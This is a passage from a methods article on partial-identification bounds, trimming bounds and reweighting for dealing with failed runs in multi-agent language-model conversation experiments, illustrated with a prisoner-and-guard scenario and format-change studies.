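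| Each success rate equals the valid one | 16.8 |

Assuming that yard time succeeds at least as often as escape in the failed runs guarantees the direction of the effect, but this is partly circular because the study set out to test that assumption. A more neutral approach is to limit how much success rates can differ between failed and valid runs. The effect disappears only if the limit allows a difference of about a factor of five, with escape succeeding five times as often in failed runs as in valid ones and yard time a fifth as often.

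The cautious-sounding assumption that failed runs succeed no more often than valid ones could be wrong if many runs broke down after an early success. An analyst would need to check when the failures occurred before relying on it.

Analysts can also assume that similar cases have similar outcomes. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) reports worst-case bounds and bounds based on this kind of assumption, with an Imbens–Manski interval for each. In a conversation experiment, the similar cases might be runs with the same personalities and nearly identical opening messages.

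Reading the failed transcripts can narrow the bounds with fewer assumptions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) proposes bounds that vary only the labels of ambiguous texts. Suppose the outcome is whether the prisoner won before the conversation broke down. If readers could establish that the prisoner had not won in at least 56 of Orca2's 77 failed escape runs, the goal effect would be positive even if the prisoner had won in the other 21 and in none of the failed yard-time runs.

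When there are too many transcripts to study closely, readers can study a random sample instead. Coppock, Kern and colleagues (2017) follow up some of the missing cases and apply worst-case bounds to those that remain unresolved, in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*. If readers could determine the outcomes of 80% of a random sample of the failed escape runs, the range for Orca2's escape rate would shrink from 38.5 points to about 7.7, plus some sampling error. The sample has to be random because the transcripts that are easiest to resolve may have different outcomes from the rest.

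## Comparing like with like among valid conversations

Some failed conversations have no outcome, although worst-case bounds assume that each has one the analyst doesn't know. For example, if the target of a persuasion attempt starts writing the persuader's lines in its third message, it has no final opinion to measure. Statisticians call this *truncation by death*, after medical trials that measure quality of life, which patients who die don't have. Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification*, argue that such an outcome isn't missing, because there is no hidden value.

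An effect is still defined for the always-valid group, the planned conversations that would have an outcome under every condition. The analyst can't identify them, because each planned conversation runs under only one condition, but the failure rates limit how many of the valid runs belong to the group. The analyst can then find the highest and lowest average outcomes that a subset of that size could have, and use them to calculate limits on the effect, called *trimming bounds*.

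### Trimming one arm

In this invented example, the experimenter runs 100 conversations with each kind of guard.

| | Abusive guard | Neutral guard |
|---|---|---|
| Valid runs | 60 | 90 |
| Harmful valid runs | 30 (50%) | 27 (30%) |

The valid-only difference is 20 points. Suppose that every run that is valid with the abusive guard would also be valid with the neutral one. This assumption is called *monotonicity*, and it means that switching to the abusive guard can cause failures but never prevent them. The bounds then take four steps:

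1. All 60 valid runs with the abusive guard belong to the always-valid group, so the group's harm rate with that guard is 50%.
2. Random assignment makes the arms alike, so about 60 of the neutral guard's runs belong to the group too. The other 30 of its 90 valid runs would have failed with an abusive guard.
3. Nobody knows which 30 those are. If they were all harmless, the group contains all 27 harmful runs and its harm rate is 27/60, or 45%. If they include all 27 harmful runs, its harm rate is 0%.
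4. The effect in the always-valid group is therefore between 50 − 45 = 5 points and 50 − 0 = 50 points.

*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008), an earlier version of the 2009 job-training paper, developed this method to measure how the American programme Job Corps affected wages. Ninety weeks after random assignment, about 54% of people had no wage to record, yet the bounds put the effect between 4.2% and 4.3%. The bounds are so close because the amount trimmed depends on the difference between the two arms' employment rates, not on how many people are out of work. Worst-case bounds at the end of the four-year study ran from −75% to 80%.

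In the guard example, the lower bound of 5 points is (30 − 27)/60. It is positive only because the abusive arm had three more harmful valid runs than the neutral arm, and that difference could easily be chance. With sampling error included, the range would start at about −12 points.

### Trimming both arms

Without monotonicity, some runs might be valid only with the abusive guard. Forty runs failed with that guard and ten with the neutral one. If no planned run would fail with both, 50 in 100 would fail with one or the other, leaving 50 in the always-valid group. Any overlap in failures would make the group larger, up to 60, the number valid with the abusive guard. The range is widest when the group is smallest, so the analyst uses 50.

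In the abusive arm, that means removing 10 of the 60 valid runs. If all 10 are harmful, 20 of the remaining 50 runs are harmful (40%), and if all 10 are harmless, 30 are (60%). In the neutral arm, it means removing 40 of 90, which leaves a harm rate between 0% and 54% (27 of 50). The effect is therefore between −14 points (40 − 54) and 60 points (60 − 0).

Aronow and colleagues give the general rule for any number of conditions. For condition z, the analyst adds up the failure rates of all the other conditions and divides by the share of runs valid under z. This gives the share of z's valid runs to remove:

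t(z) = [sum of P(V=0 | T=z′) over every other condition z′] / P(V=1 | T=z)

The average outcome under z in the always-valid group then satisfies:

average after removing the highest t(z) of valid outcomes ≤ E[Y(z) | always valid] ≤ average after removing the lowest t(z)

Here t is 10/60 for the abusive guard and 40/90 for the neutral one, as in the steps above. If t reaches 1, the group might be empty, and the data then provide no limits.

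Each extra condition increases the amount to trim. If a third guard failed in 20% of its runs, an analyst comparing all three would have to remove 30 of the abusive guard's 60 valid runs, and the abusive guard's harm rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. In the survey about nuclear weapons, Aronow and colleagues found that the bounds overlapped for all the treatments, even though the failure rates were low.

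With two conditions, the bounds are informative only if the two shares of valid runs add up to more than 100%. In the prison experiment, they add up to 54.5% for Mixtral's two goals and 19% for Mistral2's, so only the other three models give usable results. This table shows the effect of the goal on success, in percentage points, using success counts reconstructed from the preprint.

| | Valid-only difference | Always-valid group, no assumption | Always-valid group, monotonicity |
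|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 61.9 | 55.8 to 75.5 | 61.8 to 65.3 |
| Command-r | 45.5 | 44.8 to 47.9 | 45.4 to 46.4 |
| Orca2 | 16.8 | −15.4 to 57.7 | 13.0 to 17.9 |

For Llama3 and Command-r, yard time is easier to win than escape even without assuming monotonicity. For Orca2, that assumption alone narrows the range from 73 points to 5, because the model failed at nearly the same rate under both goals.

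### When monotonicity is credible

Monotonicity is easiest to defend when one condition only adds a way to fail. For example, suppose two arms use identical prompts and software, but one has a filter that blocks certain finished transcripts. The filter can only turn valid runs into failed ones. Monotonicity is much less credible when the arms differ in personality, because a personality can prevent some failures and cause others.

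Even a few exceptions can matter. In the guard example, the lower bound falls from 5 points to zero if 3 in every 100 planned runs would be valid only with the abusive guard. If failures with the two guards were unrelated, there would be six such runs in every 100, because 10% of the 60 runs that are valid with the abusive guard would have failed with a neutral one. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) develops bounds for cases like this, in which a limited fraction of subjects violate the assumption.

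The data can sometimes refute monotonicity. Imai (2008), in *Sharp bounds on the causal effects in randomized experiments with "truncation-by-death"*, points out that a condition assumed only to cause failures, never to prevent them, can't have the lower failure rate. Lee adds a check for when both arms fail at the same rate, since monotonicity then implies that the valid cases in each arm should have the same starting features. Passing these checks doesn't prove monotonicity, which Lee calls "fundamentally untestable" from outcomes, treatments and selection alone.

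Even Lee's own data violate this assumption. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) shows that Job Corps must have helped some people into work and kept others out. Semenova's method lets the direction of the effect depend on features recorded before treatment. This helps in the example of heated and calm topics, where prompt B caused failures on heated topics and prevented them on calm ones.

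| Assumption | Effect of prompt B on harm in the always-valid group |
|---|---|
| None | −45 to 21.7 points |
| Monotonicity across all runs | −8.75 points exactly |
| Monotonicity within each topic | −14.3 to 4.3 points |

Assuming monotonicity across all runs gives a single wrong estimate instead of a range, because the failure rates are equal and there is nothing to trim. Trimming heated and calm topics separately gives a range that contains the true effect of zero. The analyst trims prompt A's arm for heated topics and prompt B's arm for calm ones, then averages the two results, weighting each by the size of that topic's always-valid group.

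*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, used trimming bounds because the treatment affected who produced a document. On one task, the measured effect was −4.96 points, and both bounds were negative (−7.01 and −3.34). On another, the measured effect was +0.77, but the bounds ran from −1.58 to +1.90, so the true effect could have been negative or positive. Monotonicity is also less clear-cut on that task, according to the study.

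The analyst can also make an assumption about how harmful the fragile conversations are, meaning those that an abusive guard would break. If, with a neutral guard, they are harmful at least as often as the always-valid conversations, the always-valid group's harm rate with that guard is at most 30%. Together with monotonicity, this puts the effect between 20 and 50 points. If the fragile conversations are harmful less often, the effect is between 5 and 20 points. Imai describes a similar assumption for medical trials, where patients who would survive either treatment are probably healthier than those who would survive only one. For conversations, the analyst would need evidence from the failed transcripts to choose between the two assumptions.

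### Reweighting the survivors

Another approach is to let the surviving conversations stand in for similar ones that failed. The analyst estimates each valid conversation's chance of having been valid, given its condition and recorded features, and weights it by the inverse of that chance:

weight = 1 / P(V=1 | condition, recorded features)

With prompt B, 30 of the 50 heated conversations survived, so each counts as 50/30, or about 1.67, conversations. All 50 calm ones survived, so each counts once. The 24 harmful heated survivors count as 40 and the 5 harmful calm ones as 5, which gives 45 harmful conversations out of 100. Weighting therefore raises the harm rate from 36.25% to the correct 45%. With prompt A, every survivor gets a weight of 50/40 and the rate stays at 45%, so the false difference between the prompts disappears.

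This estimate covers all planned conversations, not only the always-valid group, so it includes how the failed conversations would have gone if they had not failed. It is correct only if those conversations would then have had the same outcomes, on average, as valid conversations with the same recorded features.

Suppose instead that 30 of prompt B's 50 heated conversations contain an insult in the second message, but nobody records the insults. All 30 turn harmful, as do 10 of the other 20. If the 20 failures all come from the conversations with an insult, 30 heated conversations survive, and 20 of them are harmful. Weighting by topic counts those 20 as 33.3, so the estimated overall harm rate is 38.3% instead of 45%. An analyst who had recorded the insults could give the ten surviving conversations with an insult a weight of three and recover the 45%. Analysts can use events during a conversation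 in this way, provided that they estimate the weights separately in each arm.

Economists also worry about unrecorded causes. Lee rejects this approach for wages because people decide whether to work partly based on the wage they could get, so those without jobs would probably have earned different wages from otherwise similar people with jobs. Measuring abuse poses the same problem when conversations fail because they are becoming abusive.

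Some methods relax the assumption by degrees. A version of it for the always-valid group, *principal ignorability*, holds that recorded features account for any difference in outcomes between that group and the other valid cases. *Beyond principal ignorability* (2026) lets the analyst specify how far this might be wrong. As the permitted error grows, the bounds widen towards those obtained without the assumption.

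Weighting also fails when a combination of condition and features has almost no valid runs. If only one of prompt B's heated conversations had been valid, it would count as 50, and the estimated harm rate would be 55% if it was harmful and 5% if it wasn't. If none had been valid, there would be nothing to weight. Trimming within topics has a similar weakness. *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (2026) notes that a cell with no observed cases in one arm has no valid bound, and that many tiny cells produce bounds too noisy to be useful. Mistral2's prison conversations are an extreme case, with 38 valid runs across 40 scenarios.

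### What repeated runs can show

Researchers can run the same conversation scenario hundreds of times from a fresh start, which they can't do with a human participant. The repeats give a failure rate for each scenario under each condition, and these rates make much better weights than broad categories such as topic. They can also reveal violations of monotonicity. If conversations with an abusive guard fail more often overall but clearly less often in one scenario, the guard must prevent some failures there.

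But repeating a scenario doesn't show which individual runs are always valid. Run 7 with the abusive guard and run 7 with the neutral guard share a number and a scenario, but the model sampled their text separately. Even if all the runs in the guard example repeat a single scenario, the valid rates of 60% and 90% are compatible with different ways of pairing runs across the two arms.

| How failures pair up across the arms | Always-valid runs per 100 | Effect in that group |
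|---|---|---|
| As many as possible in the same runs | 60 | 5 to 50 points |
| Independently | 54 | 20 points |
| None in the same runs | 50 | −14 to 60 points |

If the runs are fully independent, whether a run would be valid with one guard doesn't help predict its outcome with the other, so the effect equals the difference measured in valid conversations alone. But this result concerns imaginary pairs of separate runs, and it doesn't show that the excluded conversations were as harmful as the rest.

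Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, explain that what a model would have written after a different prompt depends both on its probabilities and on how the sampler turns random numbers into words. In the sampler they propose, each candidate word gets a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number, and the sampler picks the word with the highest score. Reusing the random numbers with another prompt then produces a definite counterpart to the original text. Using the same random seed in both arms isn't enough, because prompts of different lengths can misalign the random numbers.

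An experimenter who controls the sampler could pair the runs this way and see which pairs are valid under both prompts. However, other samplers with the same word probabilities would produce different pairs, so which runs fall in the always-valid group would partly depend on the experimenter's choice of sampler. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) shared random numbers between models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. They note that sharing changes only how the outputs are paired, not how often each output occurs. It can save money, since they needed up to 75% fewer samples to compare models on standard tests.

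Looking for reliable scenarios is more practical than looking for reliable runs. The experimenter can use one set of repeats to find scenarios that hardly ever fail under any condition, then compare outcomes in a fresh set. The result describes only those scenarios, but few exclusions remain to distort it. Ten repeats per scenario, as in the prison experiment, are too few. Even if all ten are valid, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, and it takes about 60 valid repeats in a row to show that the rate is below 5%.

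### Restarting before the breakdown

If the software has saved the conversation's history, the experimenter can return to the turn before a breakdown and sample new continuations. The share that fail estimates the chance of a breakdown from that point, and the average outcome of the rest estimates how the conversation might have ended without one.

Restarting a failed conversation partway through has an advantage over rerunning all of it, because everything before the restart stays fixed. In the earlier example, 40% of conversations turned harmful, but dropping the failed conversations gave 25%, and so did rerunning them. If an early insult makes these conversations harmful, restarting after the insult keeps it and gives the correct 40%. But if the same message produces both the abuse and the breakdown, a restart will probably replace that message with a milder one.

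In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the saved history matters, using 536 failures by teams of agents working on web tasks. Full reruns reproduced the original failure 68% of the time, while restarting from just before the failure reproduced it 81% of the time. The gap grew to 26 percentage points when the restart preserved at least nine steps. Because the point of failure can be hard to locate (three trained annotators all chose the same step in only 74% of the failures), it is worth trying several restart points to see whether the result changes.

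Luan and colleagues also reran 54 tasks that had originally succeeded, three times each. Of these 162 reruns, 85 failed, even though the sampling temperature was zero. A conversation that works after a repair may therefore have worked only because the experimenter tried again. A fair test of a repair also needs restarts without the repair. *AgentRewind* (2026) used this design to test whether agents recover better if they can return to an earlier step. It started both arms from copies of the same failed state, gave both the same record of the failure, and let only one arm go back. An experimenter could test a role reminder in the same way.

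### Preventing failures with a different format

Experimenters who prevent failures can skip most of these calculations. In the echoing study, requiring each reply to state the agent's role cut echoing to 9% in the models tested. If the experimenter uses such a format in both arms, random assignment still makes the comparison fair, but the format may also change the behaviour under study.

*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) shows that this can happen with a very small change. The study asked models to choose from many equally good answers, either in plain text or in JSON, a format that software can read easily. When the prompt was to pick a word, the most common answer's share rose from 41% in plain text to 64% in JSON. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never answered cerulean in plain text but always did in JSON. Forcing the model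 to produce valid JSON had hardly any further effect on its choices.

Enforcing the format in software can affect accuracy more than asking for it does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcement lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point with Qwen3-8B and 25 with Llama-3.1-8B. Only asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across the three models tested.

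Format doesn't always matter. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories sway models' decisions. It found a difference of only 0.2 percentage points between free text and JSON, and no significant difference for any of its eight models. The software could read a decision in all of the free-text replies but in only 96% of the JSON ones.

None of these studies measured abuse or persuasion between agents, so an experimenter should test the new format directly. A model that rarely fails in the original format, such as Command-r in the prison experiment, is a good choice for this test. The new format has almost no failures to prevent in that case, so if toxicity still changes, the format must be affecting how the agents treat each other. Results from the new format would then apply to a different system from the original one.
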